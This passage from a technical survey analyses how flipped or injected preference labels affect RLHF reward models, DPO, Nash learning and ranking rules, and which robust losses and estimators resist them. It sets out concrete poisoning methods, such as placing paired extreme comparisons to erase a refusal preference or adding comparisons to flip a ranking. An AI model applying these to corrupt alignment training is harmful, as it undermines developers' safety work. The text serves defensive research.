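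Yang and colleagues use this division to prove a bound for gradient descent. Suppose two training runs start from the same parameters, their gradients never differ by more than $\Delta$, and the curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction that training can take. With a small enough step size, the two sets of parameters stay within $\Delta/\mu$ of each other, however long training lasts. The proof assumes that the parameters stay in a bounded region, since $\mu$ could otherwise fall to zero. The bound can be loose even within such a region. If the largest margin rises from 3 to 6, the factor $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ in $\mu$ shrinks 18-fold, so the bound grows 18-fold.

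A neural policy keeps part of this structure. A flip still adds $m$ to the loss, but $m$ is no longer linear in the parameters, so the shift is

$$\beta\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

and it changes as training proceeds. If fine-tuning moves the parameters only slightly, the shift stays close to its initial value. Otherwise an attacker's calculation holds only for the parameters at which they made it, and it requires a separate pass through the network for each comparison. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* adds that the loss of a neural policy need not have a single minimum. An attacker may find flips that make the gradient zero at the target policy, yet training may end somewhere else.

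If a separate reward model is linear in fixed features, the gradient shift is $v$. The developer then trains a policy on the corrupted reward, and the identity doesn't show how the corruption will affect that policy.

### One flip among 100 comparisons

With only two responses, the model has one quantity to learn, their reward gap. If the better response wins a fraction $p$ of $n$ comparisons, the fitted gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and the curvature is $p(1-p)$. One flip against the majority should therefore lower the gap by about

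$$\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

The table compares this estimate with the exact change for $n=100$. The last column gives the factor by which the flip reduces a trained policy's odds of producing the preferred response over the other, with $\beta=0.1$.

| Tally | Reward gap | Gap after one flip | Exact fall | Estimated fall | Policy odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 3.89 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 1,100 |
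| 90 to 10 | 2.20 | 2.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| 55 to 45 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.5 |

One more dissenting label changes the fitted gap most when people nearly agree. At 99 to 1, the fit balances 99 labels with a prediction error of 0.01 against one label with an error of 0.99. A second dissenting label almost doubles the total error on that side, so the gap shrinks until the two sides balance again. At 55 to 45, there are already 45 dissenting labels, so one more makes little difference. A majority rule, by contrast, is easier to overturn at 55 to 45 because fewer labels have to flip.

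The estimate is too large at 99 to 1 because the curvature increases as the gap shrinks. A flip in the other direction removes the only dissenting label, which makes the fitted gap infinite.

Chance also makes near-unanimous gaps unreliable. The standard error, which measures how much a fitted gap would vary between honest samples of 100 comparisons, is $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. It is about 1.0 at 99 to 1 and 0.2 at 55 to 45, and in both cases it exceeds the effect of one flip. But chance errors vary in direction, while an attacker can choose flips that all push the model the same way.

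The drop in the reward gap from 4.60 to 3.89 has no practical effect on the pair itself. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the policy produces the worse response less than once in $10^{16}$ attempts at either gap. The flip matters for pairs that no annotator compared. Suppose A beats C by 99 to 1 and B beats C by 98 to 2, but no annotator compares A with B. The model puts A's reward 0.70 above B's and predicts that A would win 67% of the time. One flip between A and C makes the rewards of A and B equal, and two flips put B ahead by 0.42. The policy's odds change from 1,100 to 1 in favour of A to even after one flip, and to 64 to 1 in favour of B after two.

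Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse this effect in general. They write the Bradley–Terry prediction for one pair as a function of the probabilities for two others:

$$p_{AB}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{(1-p_{AC})(1-p_{CB})}{p_{AC}\,p_{CB}}}$$

In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli, A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. Two models learn the 2% exactly, but for A against C, one learns 99.99% and the other 98.01%. The first then predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints the first figure as about 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit. For any number $M$, there are preferences strong enough to make the prediction change more than $M$ times as fast as the probability it depends on.

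Xu and Kankanhalli also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They fixed the rate at which the first animal beat the second at 99% and varied how often the second beat the third. The data never compared the first with the third. Comparatively small changes in the data swung the trained model's preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some large swings occurred where the Bradley–Terry formula did not predict them, which they tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimisation. The experiment shows that such jumps happen in a language model, but it is weaker evidence that the formula explains them all.

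Developers can reduce the sensitivity by training the model toward less extreme probabilities, but the model then understates preferences that are nearly unanimous. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest accepting the sensitivity in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and weakening strong preferences in a general-purpose one.

### Responses that differ strongly

A comparison gains leverage when the feature difference $v$ between its responses is much larger than those in the rest of the data. Only relative size matters, because doubling every feature difference in a dataset would halve the fitted weights and leave all the rewards the same.

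Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When Distance Distracts*, using reward models built on language models. These models turn each response into a list of numbers, called a representation, which a final linear layer converts into a reward. For that layer, the size of a comparison's gradient equals the prediction error times the distance between the two responses' representations. For the layers below, the distance limits how large the gradient can be, provided the network changes smoothly. When the researchers grouped comparisons with nearly equal prediction errors, the gradients within each group still grew with distance.

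The distance between the two responses' representations depends on the kind of task. A refusal and a harmful answer to the same request are far apart, while a correct program and a copy with one logical error are close together. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs were closest together and produced the weakest gradients. A flipped safety label can therefore produce a larger update than a flipped coding label, even if the model's confidence is the same for both.

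Leverage does little harm when the model agrees with the label, because the prediction error shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. If the model gives a feature a weight of 1, a comparison that differs by 10 in that feature pulls on the weight with strength 0.0005 when its label is right and almost 10 when it is wrong. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, call mislabelled observations with extreme features "bad leverage points" and identify them as the most dangerous outliers.

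An attacker may be able to influence the model without contradicting its current preferences. If two responses differ only in a feature the model gives no weight yet, the prediction error is one half, however large the difference. If the honest comparisons rarely vary that feature, the loss also has low curvature along it, and a few injected comparisons can determine what the model learns about it.

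### How outliers flatten a logistic fit

Consider 100 comparisons in which one response is more formal than the other by one unit, and the formal response wins 90 times. The fitted value of formality is 2.20. Now add one comparison in which the more formal response loses, and let the difference in formality grow:

| Difference in the added comparison | Fitted value of formality |
|---|---|
| None added | 2.20 |
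| 1 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 0.41 |
| 100 | −0.004 |
| 1,000 | −0.003 |

One wrong comparison can erase the preference for formality, but it can't create a strong preference for informality. Once the value falls slightly below zero, the model's prediction matches the added label, and the label no longer lowers the value. A Huber regression lacks this limit because its labels can also be extreme.

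Croux and colleagues prove both halves of this result for logistic regression with $p$ parameters: an intercept (a constant added to every prediction) and $p-1$ slopes. For any given number of added outliers, the fit stays within a fixed limit wherever the attacker puts them. But $2(p-1)$ well-placed outliers can bring all the slopes as close to zero as the attacker wants.

Both proofs compare the fit with a model whose parameters are all zero. That model gives every outcome a probability of one half, so each observation adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the loss. With $n$ original observations and $k$ outliers, the total loss is $(n+k)\log 2$, and the best fit's loss can't be higher.

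To derive an upper limit, Croux and colleagues assume that the original data overlap, meaning that no choice of parameters puts all the yes outcomes on one side and all the no outcomes on the other. Then, for every direction of the parameter vector, at least one original observation is on the wrong side by at least some fixed amount $\delta$. If the vector has length $L$, that observation alone adds more than $L\delta$ to the loss. The length of the best fit therefore can't exceed $(n+k)\log 2/\delta$, wherever the outliers lie.

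To cause the collapse, the attacker places two outliers at the same distant point on each feature's axis, one labelled yes and the other no. Any fit with a noticeable slope has a boundary where its prediction changes from yes to no. If that boundary is far from one of these points, the fit is confidently wrong about one of the two outliers there. If the boundary passes near all of them, it is far from the original data, so the fit makes the same confident prediction for all the original observations, some of which have the opposite label. Either mistake raises the total loss above $(n+k)\log 2$, the loss of the zero model, so the zero model is better. Moving the outliers farther away rules out smaller and smaller slopes.

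The breakdown point is therefore at most $2(p-1)/(n+2(p-1))$, which goes to zero as the dataset grows. For ten slopes and 100,000 observations, this bound is 0.02%. Even fewer outliers can be enough. In a medical dataset of 39 observations with two features, Croux and colleagues found that a single bad leverage point pulled both slopes, originally 5.2 and 4.6, toward zero.

Only reward differences matter, so a reward model has no intercept, which simplifies the attack. For each feature, the attacker adds two comparisons of the same extreme pair of responses, with opposite winners. The attacker can also target a single feature, such as whether a response refuses a dangerous request, and erase that preference while the model keeps its others.

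If every slope shrinks to zero, the reward model rates all responses equally, and the best policy is the reference model from before preference training. The attacker has cancelled the effect of training without choosing a new behaviour. Croux and colleagues point out that this failure is hard to notice, because the standard errors don't grow without limit as they do when a logistic fit diverges to infinity.

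Their simulation used 1,000 samples, each with 100 observations and two features whose true slopes were both 0.141. They then added 11 outliers to each sample, with reversed labels and about three times the usual spread in their features. The average fitted slopes partially collapsed, falling by more than 80% to about 0.023 and 0.025. The model's accuracy on the original observations fell only from 63.8% to 59.4%, partly because the data were so noisy that even a good model could do little better than chance.

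### Adding data and replacing it

The upper limit on the fit holds only when an attacker adds data rather than replacing it. Croux and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Andreas Christmann that replacing observations can send any sensible logistic estimate to infinity. The attacker only needs to remove the overlap, which is one label when the vote is 99 to 1 and ten when it is 90 to 10. Flipping those labels makes the vote unanimous and the gap infinite. Adding labels can't do this because the original dissenting labels stay in the dataset.

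Large models may have no overlap even before an attack. With only one comparison for most pairs of responses, a network with enough parameters can fit every label, including the wrong ones. The theoretical best fit is then infinite, and only early stopping or an explicit penalty on large parameters keeps the actual fit finite. The theorem is then little help in predicting the final model, and if a label on an isolated pair is flipped, the model may learn the wrong order for that pair.

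The collapse to zero requires outliers that can be arbitrarily extreme. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* and Yang and colleagues both assume that each response's feature vector has a length of at most 1. The difference between two feature vectors then has a length of at most 2, so the attacker can't make the outliers extreme enough to complete the construction.

In the formality example, suppose the feature difference in each added comparison is at most 2 units. At a value of zero, 90 honest labels pull upward and 10 pull downward, each with strength one half, for a net upward pull of 40. Each added comparison pulls downward with a strength of at most 1, so the attacker needs 40 of them. With ten times as much honest data, the attacker would need 400. With the features limited, the number of added comparisons needed for a collapse therefore grows with the dataset, whereas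 one was enough without the limit.

Many networks provide such a limit through layer normalisation, which rescales each representation to a standard size. When Xie and colleagues added it just before the final layer of a reward model, the average RewardBench score stayed at 72.25%. Normalisation caps the leverage of each pair, but leverage still varies because some pairs remain much farther apart than others.

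### Weighting comparisons by their leverage

Statisticians can also limit an observation's influence through the fitting method. Croux and colleagues use a weighted maximum likelihood estimator that ignores observations with extreme features. It first searches for the most tightly clustered three quarters of the observations and calculates a centre and spread from those alone, so that outliers can't distort either one. It then deletes every observation that lies farther from the centre, relative to the spread, than 97.5% of normally distributed data would, and fits an ordinary logistic regression to the rest.

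In the simulation with 11 outliers, this kept the average slopes within 0.007 of the truth and the share of correct classifications at 63%. On clean data, the weighted method's mean squared error for the slopes was nearly twice the other method's, 0.010 against 0.005, because it also deletes uncorrupted observations with extreme features, which are often the most informative. Croux and colleagues are therefore generous to the weighted method when they describe the two as almost equivalent on clean data.

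The deletion rule doesn't use the labels, so an attacker can't influence it by flipping them, but it also does nothing about wrong labels on ordinary observations. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, tested an estimator that reduces the weight of both extreme features and large prediction errors. In some simulations with samples of 50 or 100, a single extreme value or 1% of flipped labels biased ordinary logistic regression. The doubly weighted estimator withstood at least 3% of either kind of error.

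The results depended heavily on the true slopes. With one set of slopes, flipping 5% of the labels hardly biased any of the methods, and Victoria-Feser had no explanation for the difference. Contamination also tended to shrink the estimated standard errors, so a corrupted fit could look more precise than a clean one.

These estimators suit datasets with a few fixed features. A reward model's representations can have thousands of dimensions and change during training, which makes a reliable centre and spread much harder to calculate. NormBT, a method from Xie and colleagues, uses a simpler weight. It multiplies each comparison's loss by the recent average distance between the representations of paired responses, then divides it by the distance for that pair. The size of the comparison's gradient at the final layer then depends only on the prediction error and can't exceed that average, so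 a pair with unusually distant representations gains no extra influence there.

NormBT raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs from 75.4% to 80.7% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 71.7% to 76.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Xie and colleagues designed it to improve learning from subtle differences and did not test it on deliberately corrupted labels. NormBT would reduce the effect of a planted comparison between two very different responses, but increase the effect of a wrong label on two nearly identical responses, where honest annotators probably make more mistakes.

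## Majorities, win rates and rankings: when order alone is robust

Under an ordinal objective, no label can record that a preference is enormous. But a few corrupted labels can reverse a narrow majority, and a rule that follows majorities then gives the opposite answer. How much corruption such a rule can withstand depends on the size of the majority in the honest data.

### Flips needed to reverse a majority

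Suppose A wins a share $\tfrac12+\delta$ of $n$ comparisons with B, which gives A a lead of $2\delta n$. Each flip takes a win from A and gives it to B, so B moves ahead after slightly more than $\delta n$ flips. Injection takes no wins from A, so it needs about twice as many comparisons. For 100 honest comparisons, the numbers are:

| Tally | Flips that put B ahead | Injected comparisons that put B ahead |
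|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 6 | 11 |
| 90 to 10 | 41 | 81 |
| 99 to 1 | 50 | 99 |

A Bradley–Terry model trained on this pair alone reverses its order at the same counts, because its reward gap, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, changes sign when the winning share $p$ crosses one half. Before that point, each flip shrinks the fitted gap but leaves the majority winner unchanged.

These counts treat the honest tally as the truth, although 55 wins in 100 could easily be luck. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, calculate how much corruption a lead can withstand after allowing for chance. They imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on A in every comparison. With a bet of size $\lambda$, and $W_s$ equal to 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins, the gambler's wealth after $t$ comparisons is

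$$K_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\Big(1+\lambda\big(W_s-\tfrac12\big)\Big)$$

If A has no real advantage and the labels are honest, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. One flip can multiply the wealth by at most $(2+\lambda)/(2-\lambda)$. Apart from that 5% risk, the lead is therefore guaranteed to withstand as many flips as the number of times we can divide the final wealth by this factor without going below 20. With $\lambda=0.5$, the method certifies a 99 to 1 lead against 36 flips and a 90 to 10 lead against 27. It certifies nothing at 55 to 45, because one unit grows to less than two for every choice of $\lambda$.

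With more data, the allowance for chance matters less. Khosravi and Huo prove that each new record lets the lead withstand close to $\delta$ more flips, or $2\delta$ more forged votes, the same rates as in the simple count. They applied the method to 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. The lead between clearly separated models withstood about 2,000 forged votes, but the method could not certify GPT-4o above Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it tested all pairs at once.

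### A small β makes DPO behave like majority rule

DPO fits a reward gap, but the policy it produces can be close to a majority vote. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a share $p$ of raters prefer one of two responses, the best policy under RLHF or DPO gives that response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the policy produces A this often:

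| Share of labels for A | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 49% | 49% | 40% | 2% | 0% |
| 45% | 45% | 12% | under 0.01% | 0% |

When labels are evenly split between two responses, the policy's probability of producing one of them changes $1/\beta$ times as fast as that response's share of the labels. Flipping one label in 100 moves that probability by one percentage point when $\beta=1$ and by about ten when $\beta=0.1$. When the labels favor A 90 to 10 and $\beta=0.1$, the policy produces A more than 99.9999% of the time both before and after a flip. So, as under majority rule, flips matter for the policy's choice between two responses only when the pair is close.

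Slocum and colleagues consider this a defect because minority views almost vanish from the model's output. They add that it can help when disagreement comes from random mistakes. In the HH-RLHF dataset they trained on, raters disagree on 37% of comparisons, and a small $\beta$ lets the majority outvote the errors. But if an attacker concentrates flips on close pairs, the policy exaggerates the false majority.

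Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, uses a separate parameter $\alpha$ to control how sharply the policy favours the majority. With $\alpha=1$ and a reference model that gives the options equal probability, the policy's probabilities equal the shares of labels, so flipping one label in 100 always moves them by one percentage point. In their experiments, however, text quality declined at high values of $\alpha$, and a middle value worked best.

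A lopsided reference model changes the number of flips an attacker needs. Suppose it favours B by 100 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$. The policy prefers A only if A wins more than 61.3% of comparisons. If A wins 65 of 100 comparisons, four flips make the policy prefer B, even though 61% of the labels still favour A. Reversing the majority would take 16 flips.

### When comparisons with a third response decide the order

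A reward model learns about many responses together, so labels on other pairs can change the order of A and B. Suppose annotators compare each pair among A, B and C 100 times. A beats B by 55 to 45, and both tie with C at 50 to 50. At the best Bradley–Terry fit, the predicted number of wins for each response $i$ equals the actual number:

$$\sum_{j\ne i}100\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\text{wins of } i$$

A response with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so when every pair has the same number of comparisons, the fitted rewards rank the responses by total wins. Here the totals are 105 for A, 100 for C and 95 for B.

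Suppose an attacker now flips 11 of A's wins over C. A drops to 94 wins and falls below B, although the comparisons between A and B still favour A by 55 to 45. The attacker could also put B ahead by flipping only six of A's wins over B, because each of those flips also adds a win for B. The indirect attack takes five more flips, but a developer who rechecks every comparison between A and B will find nothing wrong.

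Ranking by total wins, a voting rule called the Borda count, can contradict a majority preference even without an attack. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Three of the five prefer blue to red, but red comes first because it has seven wins and blue has six. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work showing that suitable weights on the Bradley–Terry loss can restore agreement with majorities. With such weights, the 11 flips against A would no longer put B ahead, but six flips between A and B still would.

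The fitted order also depends on which pairs annotators compare, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. An attacker can exploit this without adding any false labels. Suppose A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 62 to 38. A ranks first, with 110 wins to B's 107. The attacker then adds 200 comparisons between B and C, of which B wins 124, the honest rate of 62%. The extra data force the model to fit the gap between B and C more closely, while A's weak record against C holds A's reward down, so B ends up ahead of A. This works because the honest preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, which would predict from the other two pairs that A beats C about 67% of the time. If they fitted it exactly, adding comparisons at the honest rates would leave the order unchanged.

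Pooling labels across pairs can protect a ranking when each pair has only one label, as in most preference datasets. A majority rule that treats each pair separately follows that one label, so a single flip reverses the result. Suppose annotators compare all ten pairs among five responses once, and every label agrees with the order A, B, C, D, E. The responses have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. If someone flips the label between A and E, the separate rule puts E above A. By total wins, A still leads E by 3 to 1, because the totals include their comparisons with the other responses. Total wins can't correct a flip between neighbours in the order. If the flipped label is between A and B instead, B has 4 wins and A has 3, so B takes first place.

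Pooling enough comparisons can overcome a great deal of random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained on 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless versions. The paper's predicted scaling trend still held, though the fit was slightly looser. The wrong labels came from the Bradley–Terry model's own randomness, so they fell mostly on pairs with similar rewards and didn't favor any particular result. An attacker's wrong labels would not be concentrated on such pairs and would favor the result the attacker wants.

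### Breakdown of a whole ranking

When a rule ranks three or more responses, a few flipped labels can change the ranking even if no majority is close. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 61 to 39, and C beats A by 59 to 41. These majorities form a cycle, so any ranking contradicts at least one of them. The Kemeny ranking, which contradicts the fewest labels, is A, B, C, with 138 contradictions. The ranking B, C, A has 140. Flipping two of the 41 A-over-C labels swaps these totals, and A drops from first place to last. Two flips among 300 comparisons therefore reverse two of the three pairs in the ranking, although each majority still has the same winner.

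Goibert and colleagues computed the breakdown function of the Kemeny ranking for several distributions of complete rankings. In one example with four items, changing less than 5% of the distribution reverses more than half of the pairs. The attack in their proof changes the reports of some voters from the consensus ranking to its exact reverse. It needs a large share of voters if nearly all of them agree, but a tiny share can reverse the whole ranking if voters are almost indifferent.

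Goibert and colleagues also examined voters who agree on everything except the order of two neighbouring items. An attacker can swap those two with very few votes but needs far more to change anything else. The researchers compare this to fake reviews, which can lift a product above its close competitors with little effort.

Their remedy, Downward Merge, allows ties in the ranking. It starts from the Kemeny ranking and sets a threshold $\theta$. Two items may tie if the share of voters preferring one to the other is within $\theta$ of one half, and a larger group may tie only if every pair in it meets this condition. For example, 52% of voters might prefer B to C, 51% C to D, and 70% B to D. With a threshold of 0.1, B can tie with C, or C with D, but all three can't tie. The method first makes the permitted merge containing the most uneven pair, then repeats until no permitted merge remains.

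Suppose the threshold is $\theta=0.05$ and A beats B by 56 to 44. One flip turns A's lead into a tie, but putting B strictly ahead takes 12 flips, compared with 7 under majority rule. In tests with four items, allowing ties made the ranking much harder to break and barely increased average disagreement with the voters. Part of this gain comes from how Goibert and colleagues measure damage, because the distance in their main definition counts an attack that only breaks a tie as no change. A very large threshold makes the ranking unbreakable but useless, because it declares all items equal.

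Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, derive a simple guarantee for rules that average the votes before ranking. These include the Borda count and Copeland's rule, which ranks each item by how many rivals it beats minus how many beat it. The rule turns each vote into a list of numbers, or vector, and averages the vectors. Let $M$ be the length of the longest possible vector and $r$ the distance the average can move without changing the ranking. One corrupted voter among $N$ moves the average by at most $2M/N$, so the ranking is safe while the corrupted fraction is below

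$$\frac{r}{2M}$$

The distance $r$ corresponds to the margin of victory. In simulations with 3,000 voters and seven items, where corrupted voters reported the true ranking in reverse, both rules tolerated substantially more corruption than the bound guarantees. But the corrupted voters were picked at random, so the simulations don't show how well the rules withstand an attacker who chooses which votes to change. Finding the exact number of votes that changes the winner is computationally feasible for the Borda count but NP-complete for Copeland's rule, for which no known method is fast in the worst case.

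### Rankings with hostile voters

If developers know who cast each vote, they can look for voters whose answers are suspicious as a whole. In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) consider honest voters who follow the Bradley–Terry model and hostile voters, called "Byzantine" in computer science, who can vote however they like. The hostile voters know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm, and they can coordinate.

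Datar and colleagues first attack Rank-Centrality, a popular method that scores each item by the share of time a random walk spends on it, where the walk moves more often toward items that win. For some sets of true scores, hostile voters who always choose the worse item can keep the relative error above a level proportional to their share of the voters, however many items there are.

In Datar and colleagues' algorithm, each selected voter compares one item with all the items linked to it. The algorithm then adds up each voter's answers in many combinations, counting some answers positively and others negatively. For every combination, it finds the voters whose totals are far from the median. If there are too many to be honest outliers, it removes them, and it runs Rank-Centrality on the remaining votes. Datar and colleagues prove that the error tends to zero as the data grow if the hostile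 share of voters is below one half by a fixed margin. As with estimates of a centre, no algorithm can succeed for all scores once the hostile share reaches one half, because no one can tell from the data which group is honest.

This tolerance of nearly one half is consistent with six flips reversing a 55 to 45 majority, because the theorem limits the total error in the scores, and a small total error can still reverse two nearly equal items. The algorithm is also designed to keep hostile voters who do little damage to the scores overall, so someone who votes honestly on everything except one close pair could remain and help reverse that pair.

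The guarantee also needs enormous amounts of data. For the faster version of the algorithm, the proven limit on the relative error is at least

$$480\sqrt{\frac{\log\log n}{\log n}}$$

for $n$ items, which exceeds 200 for a million items and so says nothing useful. With the thresholds from the theory, the algorithm wouldn't remove any voters until there were more than $10^{21}$ items. Datar and colleagues lowered the thresholds for their experiments with 200 simulated items. When about 30% of voters were hostile and always chose the worse item, Rank-Centrality's ranking was close to random. Against the most damaging strategy they tried on it, the modified algorithm had about half the error of Rank-Centrality. On 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the improvement was smaller. Language-model datasets rarely ask one annotator to compare a response with many others, so a developer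 would have to collect the data differently to use this method.

### Win rates and Nash policies

Training a language model must produce a policy rather than a ranking. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that developers should judge policies by win rate, the chance that a response from one policy is preferred to a response from another. They prove that the only measures consistent with both people's preferences and how often each response occurs are win rate and its variants that apply an increasing function $h$ to each preference probability.

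The choice of $h$ determines how strongly labels near unanimity count. Plain win rate leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a fall from 99% to 98% counts the same as a fall from 55% to 54%. RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward corresponds to $h(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which makes the first fall 17 times as large as the second. Zhang and Ranganath also found that methods that optimise win rate directly did worse in practice than their theory suggests, because these methods are hard to train.

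Munos and colleagues use plain win rates in Nash learning from human feedback. They train a preference model to predict how often people prefer one response to another, then look for the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium, where neither of two competing policies can improve by changing. Because the preference model scores pairs rather than single responses, its ideal predictions don't depend on how often each pair appears in the data. The 200 true comparisons between B and C that changed the Bradley–Terry order would not change those predictions.

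Like RLHF, practical versions penalise distance from a reference model. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the resulting equilibrium as

$$\pi^\star(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(w(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $w(y)$ is the win rate of response $y$ against the policy $\pi^\star$ itself. With two responses and an even-handed reference model, the difference between their win rates is $p-\tfrac12$, so the odds in favour of A are $e^{(p-1/2)/\beta}$. One flip in 100 changes $p$ by 0.01 and divides the odds by $e^{0.01/\beta}$, whatever the tally.

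A fair comparison requires the Nash policy and DPO to be equally sharp near an even split, so if DPO has $\beta=0.1$, the Nash policy needs $\beta=0.025$. When labels favor A by 55 to 45, both methods then produce A 88% of the time, and one flipped label divides the odds of A by 1.5. At 99 to 1, one flipped label still divides the Nash policy's odds by 1.5, but it divides DPO's by 1,100. The Nash policy's odds stay finite even when the vote is unanimous.

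This limit applies to the game but not to the preference model. Munos and colleagues train that model with cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as logistic regression, so a comparison between two very different responses can still have leverage over it. If the model memorises the only label for a pair, flipping that label can move its prediction from near 1 to near 0. Their convergence theorem concerns the equilibrium of whatever preference model the algorithm receives, so if corrupted labels have distorted that model, the algorithm converges to the distorted model's equilibrium.

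Without the penalty, a Nash policy can also change abruptly. In the earlier example, A beats B by 55 to 45, and both tie with C. If one flip gives A a lead of 51 to 49 over C, the only equilibrium is to produce A every time. If the flip gives C the lead instead, no equilibrium ever produces A. The penalty smooths this jump, but most of it returns when $\beta$ is small.

Munos and colleagues give a contrasting example in which the Nash policy is more stable than a reward-maximising one. Three groups of people have preferences that together form a cycle, so no response beats both others. When the groups are almost equal in size, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of about one third, and a small change in group sizes shifts those probabilities only slightly. The same small change can switch which response has the highest Bradley–Terry reward. The Nash policy is stable here because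 it already mixes the responses, which it did not do in the earlier example because A or C could win outright.

### Uncertain preferences and corrupted labels

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, address these narrow leads directly. They call the problem "fragile consensus", meaning that a policy relies on a response whose lead may be no more than noise. Instead of trusting one set of preference probabilities $p^\star$, they consider every set $p$ within a chosen distance $\rho$:

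$$\sum_{i<j}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{p^\star_{ij}}+(1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-p^\star_{ij}}\right]\le\rho$$

The policy then maximises its worst-case win rate over all opponents and all preferences in this set, still with a penalty for distance from the reference model. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so the researchers solve an easier approximation and prove a limit on its error. They also prove that, for a finite list of responses, their algorithm converges to a nearly optimal policy.

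These theorems protect against corrupted labels only if the honest preferences lie within distance $\rho$ of the corrupted estimate. Suppose six flips have turned a 55 to 45 majority into 49 to 51. The honest preference is then 0.007 from the corrupted estimate, so a radius of 0.01 covers it if the other pairs are accurate. If 41 flips have turned 90 to 10 into 49 to 51, the distance is 0.38. The distances for all pairs count toward the same limit, so a widespread attack needs a larger radius. A single label gives an estimate of 0 or 1, which is infinitely far from every other preference, so developers must smooth such estimates first. Ahmed and colleagues let the user choose the radius or use statistical bounds on sampling error to set it, but they don't derive it from a number of flips.

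Their experiments also vary preferences rather than corrupt labels. They used 60 artificial games, each with three responses, one narrow lead and two wide ones. When the test radius matched the training radius, the robust policy had a better worst-case result than an ordinary Nash policy in every game. When the preferences changed little, a robust policy trained with too large a radius did worse than the ordinary one. In a text-summarisation test, three language models not used in training compared two versions of the robust policy with the ordinary one. The robust policy won five of the six comparisons, with win rates from 58% to 73%, and the sixth was a statistical tie. Horwitz and colleagues likewise study how outcomes vary across opponents and groups of people, rather than the effect of a number of false labels.

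Some theorems cover corrupted labels, but their objectives aren't purely ordinal. *SquareχPO* (2025) proves guarantees for a method related to DPO when labels follow Huber's contamination model, which allows more than random flips at a known rate. The method replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss on predicted preference probabilities. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) explains that the effect of corruption is easy to control because this squared loss is bounded, and leaves open whether similar guarantees hold for the unbounded logistic loss. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies corrupted comparisons in games between several agents, but it assumes that each agent's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption Nash learning was meant to avoid.

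## Losses that reduce or cancel the pull of suspect labels

Under DPO, a label pulls hardest when the model is most certain that it is wrong. Several newer losses change this and leave the rest of the training procedure alone. Most of them are functions $f(m)$ of the margin, so a comparison moves the model toward its label with weight

$$w(m)=-f'(m)$$

A negative weight moves the model away from the label. The limit of $w(m)$ as $m\to-\infty$ is the weight a label keeps when it conflicts very strongly with the model's preference. For DPO, $f(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ and $w(m)=\sigma(-m)$, so this limit is 1.

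### Correcting for an assumed flip rate

Suppose a developer believes that random flips have reversed a fraction $c$ of the labels. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes in the loss for the opposite label. If $\ell(m)$ is the DPO loss, cDPO minimises

$$(1-c)\,\ell(m)+c\,\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+c\,m$$

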